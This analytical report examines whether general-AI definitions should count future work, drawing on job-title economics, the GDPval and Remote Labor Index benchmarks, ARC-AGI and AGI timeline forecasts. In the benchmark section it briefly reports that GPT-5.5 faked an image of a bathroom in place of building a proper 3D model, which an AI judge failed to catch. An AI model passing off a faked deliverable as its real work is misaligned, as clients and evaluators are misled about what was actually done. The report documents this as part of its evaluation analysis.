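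People in new work earn about 2 percent more on average than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The gap depends on the age of the title. Among titles linked to technology, it is about 9 percent for those that entered the index between 2000 and 2018, 4 percent for those that entered between 1980 and 2000, and almost nothing for those that entered in the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think that new skills are scarce at first and earn less as more people learn them. They acknowledge that falling demand for ageing skills could produce the same pattern. Automation is one cause of falling demand, so we cannot tell from the shrinking gap how long people keep an advantage over machines in new work.

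### Inventions that assist workers and inventions that replace them

In the moving-target argument, new work is a response to automation. To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues linked occupations to US patents from 1920 to 2018. They call an invention augmenting if it improves or extends what an occupation produces, and automating if it does workers' tasks.

They classed a patent as augmenting an occupation if its text was similar to the occupation's job titles, which they take to describe what the occupation produces, and as automating it if the text was similar to the duties listed in the Labor Department's dictionary. For example, they classed a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails as augmenting the work of beauty workers, and a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing as automating the work of mail handlers. The same patent can augment one occupation and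 automate another, as a patent for securing data does for computer scientists and office machine operators, respectively.

The same occupations tend to attract both augmenting and automating patents, which makes their effects hard to separate. Growing demand for an occupation's output could also bring more patents and more new titles without either causing the other. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and influence many later ones. A breakthrough leads to a wave of related inventions about two decades later, and today's demand for an occupation cannot have caused a breakthrough 20 years ago. Using only the variation that came from breakthroughs, they estimated that 10 percent more augmenting patents increased the flow of new titles in an occupation by about 2 percent over a decade. Automating patents had no clear effect on new titles,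 but 10 percent more of them reduced employment by about 0.4 percent a decade. The same increase in augmenting patents raised employment by nearly as much.

Similarity between texts is a crude measure. It classifies a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat as automating the work of laundry staff, although the coat only reduces the need for laundry. A more serious worry is that the measure of augmentation uses job titles, and the outcome is also a count of job titles. Autor and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, removing each decade's new titles before matching the patents, and got similar results.

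Demand also creates new work without any particular invention. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations it hit, while changes in the age of the population sped it up in occupations whose services people wanted more, such as practical nursing. In the 2026 paper, the same economists compared counties where the US government financed large factories during the Second World War with similar counties where it did not. The two groups had the same share of workers in new titles in 1940, but by 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with these factories. Titles linked to technology accounted for most of the difference.

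These findings fit only part of the moving-target argument. New work kept appearing, but it did so where inventions or customers increased the value of what people produced, and automating an occupation did not bring it new titles. Displaced workers may still have moved to new work in other occupations, since a comparison between occupations would not detect this. But the record gives little evidence that people generally devise new tasks by looking for what the latest machine does badly. If much new work arises for other reasons, Togelius has less reason to think it preposterous that a machine would be good at it.

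### Whether new work has kept pace with automation

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, reinstatement can keep pace with displacement indefinitely, but their later estimates suggest that it has fallen behind. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they infer the gain and loss of tasks from industry data, including workers' share of each industry's income, rather than from job titles. They conclude that in the three decades from about 1987, displacement was faster than in earlier decades, especially in manufacturing, and reinstatement was weaker. They attribute the slower growth of employment in that period to these changes and to slower productivity growth.

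Their method has an obvious gap. If machines take over some of an industry's tasks while people gain others, the two changes partly cancel out, so the data may understate both. But Autor and colleagues found a similar change using patents and job titles. They estimated how much employment in an occupation changed over a decade for every 10 percent more patents of each kind:

| Period | Augmenting patents | Automating patents |
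|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | +0.5% | −0.3% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 1980–2018 | +0.3% | −0.5% |

They warn that these measures are too new to show for certain that automation has accelerated. The fall in labour's share of American income is consistent with an acceleration, however. In 2026 they estimated that this share had fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s.

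In the historical record, the creation of new work and the loss of work to machines were closer to balance for about four decades, and then automation gained ground for about three. The record therefore does not show that new work always makes up for what machines take. Nearly all of this happened before language models were in wide use.

### What a list of job titles misses

Autor and colleagues say that a new job title often reflects new expertise within an existing activity, or a small trade that has grown, "rather than a fundamentally new human endeavor". People painted nails for money long before 2000, for example. Counting such titles as new tasks therefore exaggerates how much the work has changed, at least for the purpose of judging machines. A robot that could do every beauty treatment of 1990 would have little trouble with a fingernail technician's work.

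The list also misses changes in work that keeps the same title. Autor and colleagues found that bank tellers gained relatively few new titles after 1980, although their work changed as cash machines spread. Other economists have looked for such changes in the text of job advertisements, which describe duties as well as titles. The list overstates new work when old work is renamed and understates it when work changes under the same title, and nobody knows which error is larger.

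The studies also weight titles by the number of workers, whereas the charter's definition refers to economic value. Pay gives a rough conversion. In the 2011–2023 data, workers with new titles earned about 17 percent more than other workers, before any adjustment for education or occupation. If 18.3 percent of workers earn 17 percent more than the rest, they receive about 21 percent of all earnings, so the correction is small. But it covers only the value of human work, and the charter's phrase presumably also covers valuable work that machines do.

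The most important omission is new work that people never did. The census records only jobs that people hold, and Autor and colleagues say that they cannot measure new tasks for machines. For example, nobody needed to filter junk email before email existed, and software now does almost all of it, so it is not in the index. An index built only from people's jobs will always make new work appear to go to people, however much of it machines do from the start.

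### Whether the record applies to machines that can learn

Between 1940 and 2018, people had to design a machine for each task or small group of tasks. The same was true earlier, when the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches in one American city after another between 1920 and 1940. The number of local operators in each city fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade, but the switches could only connect calls. Any other work the operators could learn was still open to them, because no machine was learning it too.

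The record fits two explanations equally well. People may have a lasting advantage in new work, as the 2018 model assumes, or they may have been the only ones able to learn it, as Kohler thinks. Either way, they would have filled the new jobs for eight decades.

A better test would compare how well machines that can learn do old and new work in the same occupation, counting titles that entered the index between 2000 and 2018 as new. If newness protects people, the machines should do worse at the new work. The few obvious cases are mixed. Many of the recent titles are in software, where AI is strong, but "Technician, fingernail" is just as recent and involves delicate work with the hands. Whether a job is physical seems to matter more than its age.

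Horses are the standard example of workers for whom no new work appeared. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Steam trains had been running in the country for more than 80 years by 1915, so anyone judging from that record could have concluded that engines would not displace horses. But tractors and lorries could do work that steam trains could not, such as ploughing fields and delivering coal to houses, and within two generations little work was left for horses. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that the role of human workers would diminish in the same way.

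The comparison with horses is inexact, because farmers bred fewer horses once they needed fewer, but people remain when demand for their labour falls. A similar change for people would appear mainly in wages and would be harder to see in a count of jobs or job titles.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in 2018 that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new tasks. The evidence from job titles supports this up to a point, since people took up thousands of new kinds of work, from programming to drama therapy, that neither horses nor tractors could have learned. That advantage explains why people fared better than horses against machines like tractors, but it gives no reason to expect the same against a machine that learned new work as well as people did.

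## Benchmarks built from samples of today's work

Job titles show what people have been paid to do, but a test is needed to find out whether a machine could do it. To turn a definition like the charter's into a test, researchers choose occupations, list their tasks, collect examples and compare AI's results with those of professionals. The list is fixed once they finish it, so the test applies a fixed-list definition even if the original definition had no date.

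In autumn 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, and the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index. By February 2026, the best AI systems matched or beat professionals on 74 percent of the tasks in GDPval and 4 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If general AI means doing most of the work on a list, these systems met the definition on GDPval but were far from meeting it on the Remote Labor Index.

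### How the tasks were chosen

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. In each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each task that the O*NET database lists for an occupation as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Up to 40 percent of an occupation's tasks could still be non-digital, and GDPval does not test those.

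Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks from their own work and matched them to O*NET's list. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a client from a price spreadsheet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each takes a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them. These involve only 14 percent of the O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted (208 of 1,470), but they cover 26 of O*NET's 41 broader work activities.

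The *Remote Labor Index* uses finished work bought from freelancers instead of commissioned exercises. It started with the 64 categories of Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and kept the 43 that suited a standard test. Freelancers sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The final set, which also includes examples from elsewhere online and a few unusual kinds of work, has 240 projects in 23 categories. Each consists of a client's brief, the input files and what the professional delivered. The projects took people 29 hours and cost about $630 on average. Most of the known completion dates fall within the previous five years, so this is roughly a sample of the work of 2020 to 2025.

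They considered O*NET too, but found it better suited to long-term jobs than to freelance projects. Even its most detailed activities include items such as "Read materials to determine needed actions", which would fit almost any project. Items that general are a poor measure of how much of the economy's work a benchmark covers, because a small sample can cover most of them without testing much.

### Grading and scores

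In GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Some graders could probably guess, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two experts agreed 71 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6 percent of comparisons.

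The Remote Labor Index instead has three evaluators decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. They spent about 11 minutes on each judgement and agreed 94 percent of the time, partly because early failures were easy to spot. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and about 18 percent of the AI deliverables had corrupted files. The best system, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects.

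Scores on both have risen quickly. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74 percent on GDPval, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from near zero to almost half in just over a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates that result to July 2026. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, gives 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 and 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, puts the nearest rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21 percent.

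### Why the same models looked so different

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent on GDPval and completed 1.7 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of work the two benchmarks include. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, delivered as documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards 3D models, animation, architectural drawings and audio, partly because evaluators have to be able to judge the results in a web browser. Models were much better at producing text than at checking their own work by looking at it or listening to it.

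The Remote Labor Index also excludes content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have provided little information. This is reasonable for measuring progress, but it lowers the score as a measure of how much freelance work AI can do. It is also a small version of the moving target. If the index were resampled every year without the categories AI had just mastered, the score could stay low forever while AI took over one category after another.

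Brand and Burnham suggest that the projects' greater length also contributed to the low scores. This fits GDPval, where models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped its own projects by how long they took people, success rates were flat or slightly higher for longer projects. For example, current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, at least outside office documents.

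The models also worked under poor conditions at first, with an hour for each project and little of the relevant software installed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the benchmark's makers had improved these conditions, so they were not the main cause of the low scores. By July 2026 each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. Because the models and their working conditions improved at the same time, the scores don't show how much each contributed to the jump to 15.8 percent.

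These differences make it hard to read either score as a share of economically valuable work. GDPval gives each of its 44 occupations 30 tasks, so an occupation with a small wage bill counts as much as one with a large wage bill. The Remote Labor Index's main score counts a $50 project the same as one that cost thousands of dollars. The index also reports dollars earned, and by that measure Manus completed $1,720 worth of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent.

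### How fast a sample goes out of date

Some GDPval tasks became outdated within months. Brand and Burnham found that by February 2026, about 5 percent of its tasks were set at a date that had passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier once the events have happened and people have written about them. Two of the published tasks relied on web pages that no longer worked. These problems mostly change how hard the tasks are, and the benchmark's makers can fix them by editing the tasks.

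A sample can also become outdated as the economy changes. The Labor Department updates O*NET several times a year but revises only some occupations each time, so the list always mixes newer and older descriptions. New job titles give a rough measure of how fast work changes. In the studies by Lin and by Autor and colleagues, work under new titles grew by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percent of employment a year. At that pace, a sample that covered all the work of 2025 would miss no more than about 4 percent of the work of 2030. Even if AI made new work appear five times as fast, the sample would miss less than a fifth.

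The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in February 2026 was much larger, at 70 percentage points. Over a few years, then, the choice of which current work to sample can affect the verdict far more than new work does. However, the estimate relies on job titles, so it misses new tasks inside old jobs, and tasks may change much faster than titles.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that clients are combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. A sample of projects from before 2025 will contain few of the new combinations, even if it includes every skill they require.

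The Remote Labor Index includes a measure called "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing its fixed list of 240 projects when each is done by the AI or the freelancer, whichever is cheaper. Like a price index, it remains meaningful after clients have moved on to other projects, but it would then describe the price of work they used to buy.

### Work that does not fit on a list

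Both benchmarks leave out physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that the physical tasks robots can already do, mostly in limited settings, make up 34 percent of American working hours. Physical work as a whole must take up more than that. Robots are cheaper than people at only 0.3 percent of job tasks, so a system that scored 100 percent on both benchmarks would leave a large part of the economy unchanged.

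These benchmarks also leave out much of the work that happens between people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, because it requires talking to the client, and project management, because it requires a team. GDPval excludes work that depends on conversation, unwritten knowledge, private data or a company's own software. In both, the AI gets one complete set of instructions and produces one result, whereas real clients change their minds and forget to mention things.

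Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of detailed instructions by cutting them to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Writing a task down in full is therefore part of the work, and in the original benchmark people had already done it for the models.

Epoch AI has tried to include more of this by testing models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and leaving them to find the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later round of six models, including those two, and reports that none met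 the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is only one small research organisation, but it can judge whether its own work is good enough more reliably than an outsider could.

Both samples also leave out the task of judging the AI's work. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this task with an AI judge, which it calibrated on older AI models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent where people gave 6.3, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8 percent where people gave 8.3. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude. To catch this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right program, and AI systems were weak at operating such programs.

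This checking takes a lot of time. GPT-5 produced GDPval deliverables about 90 times faster than the professionals, but a professional needed 109 minutes on average to review one, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that if the professional also has to redo the task whenever the AI's version is worse, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Few people were paid to check AI deliverables when O*NET's analysts described these occupations, and a higher GDPval score does not show that a machine could do the checking.

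### Tests that keep adding tasks

When Morris and colleagues proposed their levels of AGI in 2023, they argued that no fixed list could include every task a general intelligence could do. A test for it should therefore be a "living benchmark", with a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new tasks. Testers could show that a system falls short of a level by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A system that passed most of the tasks, including newly added ones, would count as general for practical purposes, because any remaining failures would be too unusual to matter. Morris and colleagues did not build such a benchmark.

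A living benchmark needs a rule for which tasks to add. If testers add tasks in proportion to what people are now paid to do, they are applying the current-work definition. If they add the tasks that AI fails, the score depends on how well they search for failures and no longer measures the share of work AI can do. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, illustrates this because its makers revised the tasks to make them harder for models. The best system scored 30 percent in February 2026, but Brand and Burnham could not tell how far the revisions had moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

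François Chollet and the ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his ARC-AGI tests, hold that general AI has arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little.

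In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on the first version of these puzzles, using a very large amount of computing power. When the second version came out in March 2025, the best systems scored in single digits, but by early 2026 a Google system had passed 80 percent. The third version consists of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. So far the makers have always been able to think of another kind of task.

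The ARC criterion answers the moving-target argument more directly than a sample of work does. Its makers deliberately look for whatever the machine does badly, as Togelius supposes displaced workers will. If skilled people searched hard and found no such task, displaced workers would probably find none either, at least among tasks that are easy for people. But much new work, such as maintaining spacecraft or practising a new branch of medicine, takes years to learn. A system could be worse than specialists at such work even if people could find no easy task that defeats it. The puzzles also leave out physical work, where tasks that are easy for people but defeat machines are not hard to find.

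Nobody could say exactly when the criterion was met, because a failed search may only mean that people did not look hard enough. Still, the evidence would build up as more people searched, and it would not depend on wages, prices or when a list was compiled.

### Tests of abilities

The cognitive framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 does not sample work, so its results do not go out of date when work changes. But someone still has to explain what those results imply for work.

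A single total score for ability can be compatible with very different results at work. GPT-5 scored 57 percent on the ten abilities defined by Hendrycks and colleagues, had a win rate of 39 percent on GDPval and completed 1.7 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Scores for each ability are more useful than the total. The Remote Labor Index traces many of the failures to weaknesses in particular abilities, especially checking complicated visual work, and many of the successes to strength in text and image creation.

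Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, try to build this connection systematically. They define 18 abilities and rate how much of each a benchmark question demands, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then use a system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level of demand it can meet for each ability. They compare this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which predicts the result at any height, unlike knowing that the athlete cleared 85 percent of past attempts. They also ask 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability is for their activities, and combine these ratings with the ability estimates into a suitability score for each system and activity.

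This makes new work easier to assess, because someone has to rate only a task's demands, without collecting examples or hiring graders. Prunty and colleagues argue that these demands are properties of the work and change far more slowly than AI does. They also found that workplace activities converge on a shared core of abilities. If new tasks draw on the same core, we could use a profile from today to learn something about them before anyone had built a benchmark. This would support Korinek and Suh's idea that new jobs recombine old pieces.

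But the employees rated how important an ability is, not how much of it the task requires, so a system can score fairly well and still be unable to do the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job depends equally on language and working memory, and a system scores 5 out of 5 on language and 2 on memory. Its weighted average is 3.5, or 70 percent, but if the job needs a memory level of 4, the system can't do it. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system meets such a threshold. Rating the demands of individual tasks would solve this, but they consider it impractical for employees, and for most jobs nobody has a set of examples to rate.

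An ability test can also leave out something that work requires. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that even a score of 100 percent on the ten abilities would not be enough for general AI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark. The only way to discover a missing ability is to try the system on real work and see it fail for a reason the profile did not predict.

Ability tests therefore reduce the problem and move it to the link between abilities and work. When the economy changes, a system's ability profile stays valid, and researchers have to update only their account of which abilities the work requires. For work that does not exist yet, they have to assume that its requirements will resemble those of current work, and they can check this only once examples of the new work appear. Prunty and colleagues recommend using their scores to decide which systems to try out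 in a workplace, much as an employer uses an aptitude test to choose applicants for a trial period.

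## Forecasts of when work will be automated

Forecasters who estimate when AI will be able to do all or nearly all work have to decide whether to count work that does not exist yet. Few state that decision clearly. The choice makes little difference to a forecast for next year, but it can change what a forecast for 2050 or 2116 means.

### A survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in autumn 2023 and asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. For both questions, respondents had to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them, and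 ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

The combined answers gave an even chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are 69 years apart, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have changed people's expectations. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have assumed, despite the instructions, that the second milestone required employers to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues seem to have read the question this way too, since they describe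 the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment.

New work is not among these explanations, although both milestones, read literally, include it. Before answering the second question, respondents had to name an *existing* occupation that they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, which directed their attention to the present. They most often named computing and mathematical occupations, which include AI research, ahead of science and health care.

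A respondent who took account of new work would have found it hard to give any date, because machines cannot reach either milestone while they need time to learn each new task. Most respondents were therefore presumably thinking about today's work, or assuming that machines would learn new work as soon as it appears. The answers do not show which respondents made which of these very different assumptions.

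The dates also depended on how Grace and colleagues asked the question. Half the respondents estimated the chance that a milestone would arrive by certain years, and the other half named the years by which it would have certain chances of arriving. For the milestone about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The combined date was 2047, down from 2060 in a similar survey in 2022. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

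The 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is now mainly of historical interest, although in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large expert survey. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues published a journal version of the paper in October 2025, but it reports the same 2023 answers.

### A panel that compares AI with the professionals of 2025

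The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records of prediction. The institute polls the panel regularly, and in April and May 2026 it asked when a commercially available AI system would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

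The human standard is "based on 2025 performance". An occupation that first appears in 2035 has no professionals of 2025 to compare with, so the most natural reading leaves new occupations out. It is less clear whether new tasks within existing occupations count, because the definition gives no date for the list of tasks. Suppose accountants in 2040 spend a third of their time on tasks that no accountant had in 2025, and an AI system can do only the older tasks. Two panellists could reasonably disagree about whether the system passes, since it has mastered accountancy as it was in 2025 but can do only two thirds of what accountants do in 2040. A footnote to the results makes this harder to settle, because it describes the milestone as beating top human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks" without mentioning 2025.

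The institute asked for the probability that more than half the panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent and the year 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80 percent, and the year 2047. These years all assume that the panel will agree before 2100. If we include the 20 percent chance that it will not, the experts' answers imply that the probability of agreement reaches 50 percent only in about 2057.

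The cost limit also makes this a poor forecast of when employers will replace people. A system that costs four times as much as an accountant could meet the definition while every accounting firm kept its staff. The AI Impacts questions were stricter because they required machines to be cheaper than people.

The panel's near-term expectations were too cautious. The institute also asked about METR's measure of the length of software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80 percent of the time. When the poll opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the poll closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within three weeks, AI had made more than four fifths of the progress that experts expected by December. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's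 later dates are also too late, though it does not show that 2050 is wrong.

### Milestones without a list of tasks

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, avoids listing tasks by asking what a company would choose. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as AI good enough that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They all think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Before this update, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

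Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. Simple extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks the chance of such a researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 percent. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people act to slow progress.

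New occupations elsewhere in the economy do not affect this milestone. New tasks within AI research do count, because an AI team without people would have to do whatever the research then required, including managing and checking its own work. But these tasks do not change the standard for reaching the milestone, because the company judges the two teams by their results.

But researchers could still have useful work to do after the milestone is met. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best people alone produce 100 units of progress a year, AI alone produces 110, and the two together produce 150. The milestone is met because the company would choose AI over people if it could have only one. It would still lose 40 units by dismissing its researchers, who might by then be doing tasks that did not exist in 2026. The same is true of the group's milestone for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines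 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an AI for which a company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and so be able to automate all white-collar work. The forecast would in principle include new tasks, but few can appear in little more than a year.

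In early 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a different milestone, the point when AI systems, with their chips, power stations and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Much of today's valuable work, such as teaching children or cutting hair, would be irrelevant. New work would still matter, because the systems would have to find new sources of power and materials and adapt to changes in the environment. But only work the machines needed would count, so new consumer demand would not make the milestone harder to reach.

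### Scenarios for 2030

In a September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues give scenarios instead of dates. They ask what would happen to the American economy by the start of 2030 under three assumptions about how fast AI advances, and they assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

In these scenarios, AI can directly affect only the tasks of cognitive occupations, which cover management, the professions, sales and office work and employ about 62 percent of workers. The rest include electricians and construction workers. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks people gain. Two further settings determine how easily displaced workers find jobs.

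| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work done by AI or with its help | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Share of that work done by AI alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 tasks automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
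| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues describe the extreme scenario as one in which AI performs "almost half of today's cognitive work". They use a fixed list of tasks, each weighted by its share of pay in 2024, so new tasks cannot change the percentage. Counting them would make little difference over so short a period. In the substantial scenario, new tasks make up about 2 percent of all work in 2030, and including them would lower the share of cognitive work done by or with AI from about 19.2 to 18.6 percent.

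New tasks matter more for employment and income. In the scenarios, cognitive workers start doing them immediately, and machines do not take them over before 2030. For the modest scenario, Korinek and colleagues chose 50 new tasks per 100 automated because Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated about that ratio for 1987 to 2017. Between 1947 and 1987, new and automated tasks roughly balanced. All three scenarios therefore assume fewer new tasks per automated task than in that earlier period.

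The zero in the extreme scenario means that AI creates no new tasks *for people*. The economy could still have a lot of new work that AI does from the start, so the ratio depends on both how much new work appears and how soon machines can do it. If we solve the paper's equations for an economy with full employment, labour's share of income in the extreme scenario is about 45 percent, and changing the ratio from 0 to 50 raises it to about 55 percent.

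Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-worthy discovery. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight by 2030. Fifty-two percent expected it to run a small online business without employees by then, and 39 percent expected it to make the Nobel-level discovery, although 40 percent said AI would never make one. They also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. When they put the answers into their model, the results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI.

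The survey did not ask how much new work people expected, so it provides no evidence about whether the public expects new occupations to replace lost ones. For every respondent, the model used the substantial scenario's ratio of 25 new tasks per 100 automated. The survey does suggest that a short list of tasks can exaggerate what AI will do in actual jobs. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks implied that AI could do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but the same workers expected it to be able to do only 27 percent of their own work.

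Economists who reviewed the model also disagreed about how much work would remain. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios for general readers.

### How the automation lag changes the result

A formula extends the earlier calculation about Kohler's reply to other rates of new work and other lags. It is an illustration, not a forecast. New tasks again replace older ones evenly, and machines can do every task older than the lag. If new tasks take over work at a rate of *n* a year, a share e^(−*nL*) of the earlier work remains after *L* years. With a lag of *L* years, the share of work that machines cannot do is therefore

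1 − e^(−*nL*).

The record of American job titles gives a rough value for *n*. If 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in work that was new since 1940, then 40 percent of the earlier work remained after 78 years, and *n* is about 1.2 percent a year. The 60 percent is probably too high, so the table also uses a share of one third, which makes *n* about 0.5 percent. The last row shows the result if AI made new work appear ten times as fast as the higher estimate.

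| New work a year | Lag of 40 years | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1.2% | 37% | 11% | 1% |
| 12% | 99% | 69% | 11% |

When new work appears at the historical rate of 1.2 percent a year, the share of work that machines cannot do is 37 percent if they take 40 years to learn each new task and 1 percent if they take one year. The share depends only on the rate of new work multiplied by this lag, so a rate ten times higher with a one-year lag gives 11 percent, the same as the historical rate with a ten-year lag.

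At 1.2 percent a year, machines could do half of current work if they learned new tasks within about 59 years, and 90 percent if they learned them within about nine years. To do 99 percent, they would have to learn new tasks within about ten months, and to do all of it, they would have to learn them immediately.

Doubling the rate at which work changes therefore has the same effect as doubling the lag before machines learn new tasks. The lag matters more in the long run because it could fall almost to zero, while the rate is limited by how fast people can learn new tasks. If machines learned each task within a month, keeping 37 percent of work beyond them would require half of all work to change about every six weeks, which would leave almost nobody enough time to train.

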